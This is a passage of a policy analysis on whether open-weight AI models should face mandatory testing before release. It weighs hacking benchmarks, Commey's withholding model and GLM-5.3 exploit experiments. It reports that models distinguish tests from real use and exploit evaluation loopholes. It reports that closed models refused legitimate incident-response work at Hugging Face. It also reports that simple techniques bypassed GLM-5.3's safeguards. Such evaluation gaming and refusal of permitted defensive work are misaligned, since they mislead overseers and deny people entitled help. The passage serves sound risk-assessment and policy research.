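His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. Open weights may add to the danger because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But a rule for American businesses would not stop terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

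Amodei proposed three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He considers this the most direct answer to his first fear, because China cannot make enough advanced chips itself.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.
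- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Only the testing proposal would restrict what developers publish. Amodei wrote that the answer to whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". In the post, he does not set a pass mark or say what would happen to a model that failed.

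### What the tests would involve

Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He wanted qualified outsiders to test them, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model was too dangerous.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, gave more detail. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. They would also give an independent evaluator access to their strongest models and unredacted risk reports, and the evaluator would publish its own assessment.

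If the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines, a halt to further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways lawmakers could keep the agency from abusing this power, such as making it go to court for each penalty or forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

Much of this suits closed models better than open ones. The evaluator reviews risk reports that developers publish every six months. That may be often enough when a developer can still switch a model off, but the review could come too late once the weights are public. To cover open models properly, lawmakers would have to require an outside test before each major release.

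The other large closed laboratories have moved in a similar direction. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). In June, CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory federal evaluations before release but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could deploy its model. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would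 let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Why an irreversible decision favors waiting

The main argument for testing capable models before release is that a developer can delay publishing a model but cannot take it back once it is published.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4 percent chance that its new open model is dangerous. Publishing the model brings 100 units of benefit if it is harmless and 2,000 units of loss if it is dangerous. On average, publishing now gains 96 units and loses 80, for a net gain of 16. Suppose a month of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would lose 5 units of benefit. If the developer tests first and publishes only a harmless model, the expected gain rises to 91. Even with a test that missed half of all dangerous models, the expected gain would be 51.

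Now suppose the model is closed, so the developer can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to 200 units. Releasing it immediately has an expected gain of 88, and the perfect test adds only 3. The chance of danger is the same in both cases, but the test is worth far more for the open model because the developer cannot withdraw it after release. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

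Delaying release to test a model helps only if the developer learns something from the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warned that lower-budget tests can make a model look weaker than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A falsely reassuring result matters more for an open model because the developer cannot act on evidence that emerges after release.

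The case for testing is also weaker if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, because most of the expected loss of 80 units would then occur anyway. Testing is therefore most valuable for the first open model to reach a new level of ability.

Waiting can also harm the people it is meant to protect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. If a developer withholds a model, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders will both eventually find a substitute, whether by stealing one, distilling one or waiting for a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. For an equally useful model, that is also how much publication would add to the group's expected capability at that point.

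In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication would have added 0.39 to attackers' capability and 0.50 to defenders', so withholding the model holds defenders back more than attackers. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would have added 0.82 to attackers' capability and 0.22 to defenders', so it mostly helps attackers. Low-skilled attackers complicate both cases because they have few other ways to get a strong model, so they gain almost the full benefit from publication.

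Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44 percent of the combinations, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. The model is more useful for identifying what officials would need to measure, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

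A short test also affects defenders less than a long restriction does. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute. A 30-day review, the maximum in the White House's voluntary framework, does defenders little harm by comparison, but it also gives them little head start. At the baseline rates, defenders who received a model 30 days early would have about an 18 percent chance of putting protection in place before attackers found a substitute or the public got the weights, compared with about 70 percent if they received it a year early. A month may be long enough to find out that a model is dangerous, but it is probably too short to prepare for its release.

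### Why biology may favor attackers

Biology is Amodei's main example of a field where wide access could help attackers more than defenders. He worries that models may become capable enough to let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, whereas defending against such a weapon takes years even in the best case.

In computer security, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair the same flaw. Copying the repair to millions of machines is easy, although some owners will be slow to install it. Defenders against a new biological virus have to detect the outbreak, develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. AI may speed up design, but it cannot do much to shorten a trial that has to observe patients over time. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, which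 was exceptionally fast. Even so, the virus killed large numbers of people before most of the population could get a vaccine.

An attacker still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work, and a model's instructions may not be enough. Societies can also prepare defences that don't depend on the model. Bengio and colleagues list screening of DNA orders, early detection networks and stockpiles of medical supplies. They cite one study that finds biology currently favours offence and that AI may tilt the balance further. One study is weak support for a general conclusion, and Amodei presents the claim as a worry that testing should examine.

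If he is right, though, one of the best arguments for openness fails in this area. Giving a model to a million honest people and ten dangerous ones is reasonable when the million can protect everyone from the ten, but not if a single attack can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

### Supporters who do not sell closed models

Anthropic's interests deserve the same scrutiny as Nvidia's. It sells access to closed models, so it would profit from a test that held back open rivals. Chip controls would also slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its products. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they depend on the same business model. Some of Anthropic's positions could also cost it money. It opposes a ban that would remove cheap Chinese competition, and it wants a government agency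 to be able to stop Anthropic's own releases.

AISI, a government body with no closed models to sell, makes much the same argument. It calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends that auditors get full access to the weights before release and try to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it. AISI presents this as good practice and does not ask for a law.

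Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations in the *International AI Safety Report*, but they write that developers of open-weight models should not release them without evaluating the risks, including what bad actors could do by fine-tuning them. The report is not entirely independent, since AISI provided the secretariat and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face were among the reviewers. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on demonstrated safety. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), the American advocacy group ARI called for the government to replace voluntary oversight with "structured pre-deployment assurance".

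Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, is a surprising supporter of testing before release. It wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework's guidelines are stricter for open models than for closed ones. Z.ai followed a similar approach with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Because Z.ai depends on open releases, it has little commercial reason to exaggerate their dangers, although it may want to look responsible to foreign customers.

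Most of these supporters want a testing rule, which gives a developer the chance to show that a particular model is safe enough, rather than a fixed limit on how capable an open model can be. A fixed limit would block the publication of any model above a certain level of ability, whatever precautions the developer had taken. Ilya Sutskever seemed to have something like this in mind in 2023, when he said that openness would become irresponsible at some point. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. Tse and colleagues would combine a limit with testing by suspending the release of any model that crossed a "red line", for instance on biological threats, until the developer had evaluated it again.

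### When a test works as a ban

Opponents have good reason to worry that no strong open model could pass a testing rule, which would make the rule amount to a ban. According to AISI, an attacker can undo current fine-tuned safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples, so a careful tester has to remove them and measure what the model can do without them. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because of the protections its developer runs around it.

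Tse and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. If both kinds of model had to meet one safety standard, open models would fail more often. Supporters of testing should admit this, since a rule for "open and closed" models sounds more neutral than its results would be.

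Some capable open models can still pass such tests. To test gpt-oss before publishing it in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could also help, because a model could then be good at law, mathematics and most of biology while knowing very little about making pathogens dangerous. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" for safer open models.

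Filtering has limits because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a user can give the model the missing information from another source. Hacking ability is also harder to filter out than knowledge of pathogens, because a model that excels at finding software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. A strict test might therefore leave a realistic path to publication for models dangerous only in biology, but block nearly every open model at the frontier in programming.

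How closely a testing law would resemble a ban depends on what counts as failing. If testers ask whether a model is dangerous in itself, open models may fail permanently once they reach a certain level of capability. If testers ask only how much risk a model adds to that of models already available, an open model could pass once similar ones were out. This second standard is fairer to developers but lets the total risk grow. Lawmakers would have to choose between the two standards or combine them.

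### The cost for small developers

The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) objects that most publishers of open weights could not afford mandatory testing and strict security. It calls Amodei's silence on this in his June essay a conspicuous gap.

He addressed it in July with the exemption for less capable models. Anthropic's framework would exempt any company below both its revenue and spending limits. Tse and colleagues would require only simplified evaluations for models well below the frontier, and would require outside audits only for models that surpass the best closed ones.

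Some tests cost little to run. AISI simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts with Opus would cost about $850. Specialists' time, repeated fine-tuning and much longer runs probably account for most of the expense of testing. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would also make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

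Exemptions based on money can miss dangerous models. American bills often determine coverage by computing power, training cost or revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But distillation and better training methods keep lowering the cost of a capable model, so a small company could eventually publish a dangerous one and still be exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on ability may become necessary. Small developers would then need a cheap preliminary test to find out whether their models required the more expensive full test.

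### Developers outside American law

An American testing law would bind Amazon and Meta but not Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and stronger than Amazon's Ergo, so delaying Ergo for a test would have kept very little from an attacker. Such a law would do more good if an American company were about to publish the world's strongest open model.

Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work and would need to include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. The industry proposals he supports would cover the most capable models from any country. Without China's help, the United States could enforce such a rule only against people and companies within its reach, such as American cloud providers. Criminals would go on using untested weights, which is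 the same objection Amodei raises to a ban on Chinese models.

Governments can test foreign models without a treaty, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. The two institutes could warn defenders about the model, but they had no power to delay its release. Z.ai's guidelines show that at least one leading Chinese developer is willing to test before it publishes, but the guidelines are voluntary, and Moonshot did not help write them.

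## How much risk open release adds

A testing rule is worthwhile only if open release adds real risk. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to determine whether it does. Researchers have since measured parts of that risk, mostly in computer security, where they can check automatically whether an attack worked.

The dispute is over how far open models trail closed ones, whether openness helps attackers, whether it helps defenders, and whether keeping a model private delays anyone.

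### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as figuring out how an unfamiliar program works or exploiting a flaw in a website. Some suit a data analyst with no security training, and eight usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

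The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks also have no human defenders or alarms. But AISI may have slightly underrated open models, because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them.

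Open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore make more attempts with the open model, which partly makes up for its lower skill.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separately tested GLM-5.2 and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The newest measurement of hacking ability is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several security tests.

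| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 3 |

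Open models are months behind closed ones. The figures don't show whether the gap is still shrinking, because each tester used different tasks. Closed models improved suddenly in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

A general index is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model overall in July, but when the British and American institutes tested it on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. A developer can close the gap in one dangerous skill quickly by training for it. Z.ai has since trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities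 by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, though lower at exploiting them (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

The gap also does not give every defender the same amount of time. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a small company outside that group got no head start from it.

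### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed case so far that an open model had increased the danger. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Z.ai's model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. It also compared GLM-5.3's safeguards with Claude's. The researchers ran all the tests in isolated environments.

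*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from tests of how well models can exploit software flaws. In ExploitBench, a model must build a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, with 100 tasks from open-source projects, a model must take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

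One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

In simulated misuse tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

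These results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview at building attacks. The differences between the two are too small to rank them. The comparison with GLM-5.2, which scored zero, matters more for marginal risk because attackers could already download that model. Four percent is a low success rate, but an attacker running a private copy can keep trying.

The safeguard comparison is harder to interpret. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and the failure of a technique on Claude does not prove that Claude is secure, as the June episode with Fable 5 showed.

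According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai says it added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and Vonk estimates that removing it costs about $1,200.

A month later, Epoch AI published a more realistic experiment. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes for the Firefox browser during that interval. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model produced a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from September 17 to October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026),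 an article on a Russian Linux site.

All six successful attacks also relied on the same previously unpublished flaw, so they are less independent than they sound. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed the flaw on October 27 after Epoch reported it. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can endanger a widely used product at low cost, but without the same trial on other models, it can't show how much of that danger is new.

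### The critics' replies

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued in early autumn that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more attacks but not a different kind of danger. By then, he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He called the warnings about open models a "falsifiable prediction" that was on course to fail.

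By October 30, researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people were calling the month "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but had become nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for the expensive disruption ahead. He also pointed out that a criminal exploiting a flaw like the one in Firefox still has to get victims to visit the page.

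October's events do not settle how much risk open release adds. A disclosed flaw is often one that a defender found and can now repair. Anthropic's partners also found more than 10,000 flaws using Mythos Preview, a closed model. To attribute harm to open release, investigators would need to show that an attacker used downloaded weights and could not have caused the same harm without them. They will rarely have that evidence, because an attacker running a private copy leaves no account records with the developer. For the same reason, a month without reported harm after GLM-5.3 came out is weak evidence of safety.

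Joshua Saxe had made a broader case for openness in July, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He argued that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to check that software before releasing it. He also argued that a skilled team gains less from a new model because it can already break into any organisation with older techniques. Criminals, he noted, have had AI that can help them deceive people for several years, and it has not transformed their operations.

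Saxe (2026) also observes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, which their developers monitor, and that attackers can train an open model further for attack. This supports his conclusion that restrictions on closed models do little good, but it also implies that attackers get something from open models that they can't get from closed ones. His point about skilled teams doesn't cover people with less skill, who have the most to gain.

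Hardware is not much of a barrier to hacking with the largest open models. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Moonshot's guidance, but an attacker can rent computing power, and Epoch's Firefox attack cost about as much as a laptop. Tse and colleagues, in the framework that Z.ai helped write, think the danger from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

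### Biology and documented misuse

The evidence is much thinner in biology, the field that worries Amodei most. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

CAISI measured how often the model refused, but not whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. A better experiment would give people harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps and compare those using an open model with those using a closed model, a search engine or textbooks.

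The evidence of everyday harm is stronger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Openness has clearly added to this harm, since a closed service could block such requests. Causing it doesn't require a frontier model, so a testing law that covered only the most capable models would miss it.

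Casper and colleagues also cite open language models trained specifically for malicious tasks, and thousands modified to stop refusing requests. The number of modified models is a poor measure of harm, because people who work in security also have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse.

### What safeguards for open models can do

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer. They use two OpenAI models to show that developers cannot recall an open model once it is released. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

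Filtering the training data has worked best when developers removed a whole technical field, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's data was ineffective. One method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking at all.

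Developers can also train a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Someone with enough data and effort can still remove them from any model, so the realistic aim is to make removal require more of both. Even safeguards that are easy to remove can be useful against people who are not determined. Labels on AI-generated content have a similar weakness. A closed provider can add a hidden mark to everything its model produces, but Tse and colleagues point out that users of an open model can leave the mark out.

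Safeguards for open models are therefore most promising in biology, where the evidence of added risk is weakest, and least promising in hacking, where open models have shown the most dangerous capabilities.

### What the Hugging Face case shows

Open weights helped defenders investigate at least one real emergency, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models. According to Commey, Hugging Face's response team used AI agents to search more than 17,000 recorded actions for signs of compromise and for stolen credentials.

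The commercial models the team tried first refused the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face did not name the models' providers. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

This case shows that closed models can fail a legitimate defender when it matters, and that an open model months behind the frontier can be good enough to replace them. A single case can't show how often this happens. Nobody ran the same investigation with other tools, so how much GLM-5.2 helped is also unknown. A provider might have lifted the block if Hugging Face had reached the right person, but no public record shows how long that would have taken.

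OpenAI's August investigation found that the intrusion came mainly from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards, so it is not evidence against closed models in ordinary use. Publishing more models would not have prevented it.

Hugging Face recommended that closed providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject. Commey suggests that providers could also create an emergency mode for identified responders, with detailed records and a later review. A defender's own model need not be public, since a developer could license the weights privately to hospitals, power companies and national response teams. That option makes the case a weaker argument for open release, although small organisations would probably be the last to get a private licence.

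Restricted access has helped defenders too, as the 10,000 flaws found through Anthropic's programme show. But finding a flaw protects no one until people install the fix. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders, but the announcement gave no figure for how many had been fixed. Researchers have no comparable count of the flaws defenders have found with open models.

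### Whether withholding a model delays anyone

Mythos Preview is a useful test of what one developer can achieve by keeping a model private. Anthropic announced it on April 7. Z.ai announced a model with similar attack capabilities in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept the public from downloading a model with these capabilities for nearly five months.

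On June 26, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had already overtaken the debate. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just issued a warning, which he read as a sign that they no longer believed anyone could keep such hacking abilities from malicious users. He was right about where open models were heading, but his claim was about two months early. GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time, later scored zero on the test where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.

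We can't tell from the five-month figure who was delayed. A foreign intelligence service might have stolen or built something equivalent by May, while a small hospital might still have had nothing in August. Commey tries to separate these groups with a mathematical model of withholding.

Skilled attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a yearly rate λ<sub>S</sub>, and defenders do so at a yearly rate λ<sub>D</sub>. Opportunists hardly search for substitutes. The harm to society depends on how far attackers' abilities exceed defenders'. Society also gains ordinary benefits from access, suffers misuse by opportunists, and takes a one-time loss because release is irreversible. A discount rate, ρ, reduces the weight of later gains and losses.

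If the developer withholds the model, a group has a substitute for λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years. This rises with λ, so withholding gives skilled attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. With ρ at 0.35 and baseline rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, attackers have a substitute for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, an advantage of about two months.

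Release isn't justified just because attackers would have found a substitute sooner than defenders. If the model is more useful for attack than for defence, publishing it can still help attackers more. In one of Commey's examples, attackers search four times as fast as defenders (2 against 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. After a year, publication has added 0.68 to attackers' expected ability and 0.61 to defenders'.

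The other terms matter too, as a special case shows. Suppose that a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so withholding this one does nothing to that state. Release is still worthwhile only if the ordinary benefits and the help to defenders outweigh the opportunists' misuse and the irreversible loss. Commey's baseline values give the following yearly amounts, in arbitrary units of welfare:

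| Compared with keeping the model private | Open weights with safeguards | Open weights with minimal restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Added ordinary benefit | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Added misuse by opportunists | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Irreversible loss, spread over time | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Help to defenders needed to break even | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Open release with safeguards is worthwhile even if it helps defenders only a little, but with minimal restrictions it has to help them more than five times as much. Safeguards make this difference because, although skilled attackers can remove them, they still deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse in the baseline.

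These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Across Commey's 2,048 combinations of them, keeping the model private was best in 25 percent of cases where skilled attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13 percent where they were fastest. It was best in 2.5 percent of cases where misuse by opportunists was lowest and in 38 percent where it was highest. The best choice in this analysis therefore depended more on how many casual criminals would use a free copy, and how much damage they would do, than on how quickly skilled attackers could find substitutes. Supporters of open release often focus on skilled attackers, arguing that they will get the technology anyway.

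Another weakness of the model is that it treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, so it leaves out any event that gives everyone a substitute at once. Z.ai's recent release of GLM-5.3 was such an event, since attackers and defenders could download the weights on the same day. A foreign release is now one of the most likely ways for withholding a model to fail. When it happens, the important difference between the groups is how quickly they can use the new model. Commey tests such delays separately and finds that immediate release with safeguards beats a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general can use the published model sooner than skilled attackers can.

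### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of open release should change their view if investigators trace a serious attack to a downloaded model and show that the attackers could not have carried it out with an older open model or a monitored closed one. Researchers could also look for evidence before any such attack. They could give people of modest skill an open model with its safeguards removed, give similar groups a monitored closed model or last year's open model, and ask all of them to attack a realistic test network with active defenders. If the first group did much better, the difference would directly measure the risk that open release adds.

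Supporters of testing should soften their position if the groups did equally well. They should also reconsider if capable attackers had equivalent tools within weeks of a closed release, because holding back an open model would then mainly delay defenders. If records of refusals showed that closed providers often blocked legitimate emergency work and took days to reverse the decision, the Hugging Face case would look like part of a pattern, and restriction would do more harm than its supporters assume.

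A year of experience with GLM-5.3 should also provide some evidence about the risk to computer security. If serious attacks do not rise above the existing trend, Lambert's original view will look much stronger. For this test to be fair, both sides would have to agree beforehand on which attacks to count and how to account for criminals' use of closed models.

A year without incidents would be much less reassuring about biology, because the fear is of a single rare attack that kills a great many people. Controlled trials with harmless materials are better evidence. If novices with an unrestricted open model did no better at the relevant laboratory work than novices with a search engine, the biological case for withholding that model would be weak. If they did much better, it would be hard to defend releasing the model and waiting to see what happened.

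## How public framing enters a company's decision to publish

Most of what a company gains or loses by publishing a model's weights would be the same if nobody in Washington cared about open models. Framing open models in terms of danger, science or China affects a company's decision to publish only when it changes what managers expect to gain or lose, or what they think is right.

### What a company gains

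Outsiders improve a published model without being paid by its developer. They fine-tune it for new tasks, report bugs and work out how to run it on cheaper machines. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the developer can easily build that work back into its own products. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Alibaba didn't have to pay for these, though most are probably useless to it.

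A free model also spreads faster. Programmers who build a product on one family of models learn its quirks and write tests and instructions for it, so they find the next model from that family easier to adopt than an unfamiliar one. Publishing also helps with hiring, as Bostrom noted in 2017.

Many companies give a model away to sell something else. Google published TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, and designed it to work easily with the chips in its own cloud, according to research quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). Alibaba publishes Qwen and charges customers for hosting it. The newsletter A Letter a Day uses the term "layer defense" for a related strategy, in which a company that makes its money in one part of an industry funds free products in another, so that nobody there can charge much.

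That last strategy also suits a company that has fallen behind. If few people pay for its model, it loses little by publishing, and the free model limits what the leader can charge.

### What a company gives up

The developer of a closed model sets its price. Once a model's weights are public, competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The decision to publish therefore involves a lot of money. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* reports that closed models cost users six times as much as open ones on average and still had about 80 percent of usage.

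Those figures describe 2025, and open models have since gained a lot of market share. Taboga (2026) estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 23 percent of the traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026, down from 64 percent in January 2025. But total traffic had grown about a hundredfold, so those four companies were handling nearly forty times as much text as before and still have a great deal of revenue to protect.

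A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't lose all its customers, because most of them buy a service rather than the weights alone. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, says the service also includes the software around the model, search and other tools, fast servers, technical support, and a contract with somebody who is liable if things go wrong. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3 because it had too few machines to serve them. If a small developer with too few machines publishes its weights, a larger cloud company may sell the service instead. Moonshot's licence, which requires large hosts to negotiate first, is one way to keep some of that revenue.

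Publishing a model also lets anyone who runs it on their own computer see the full intermediate reasoning it produces before it answers. Closed providers often hide or shorten this reasoning, which Taboga considers the most valuable material for distillation. The Manhattan Institute says fear of distillation is part of why the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed.

Finally, the developer gives up control over the model, which is the loss that matters most when something goes wrong in public.

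### Why the balance differs between developers

| Developer | Main income | Main reason to publish | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Hardware | More people run models and need chips | Goodwill of customers that sell closed models |
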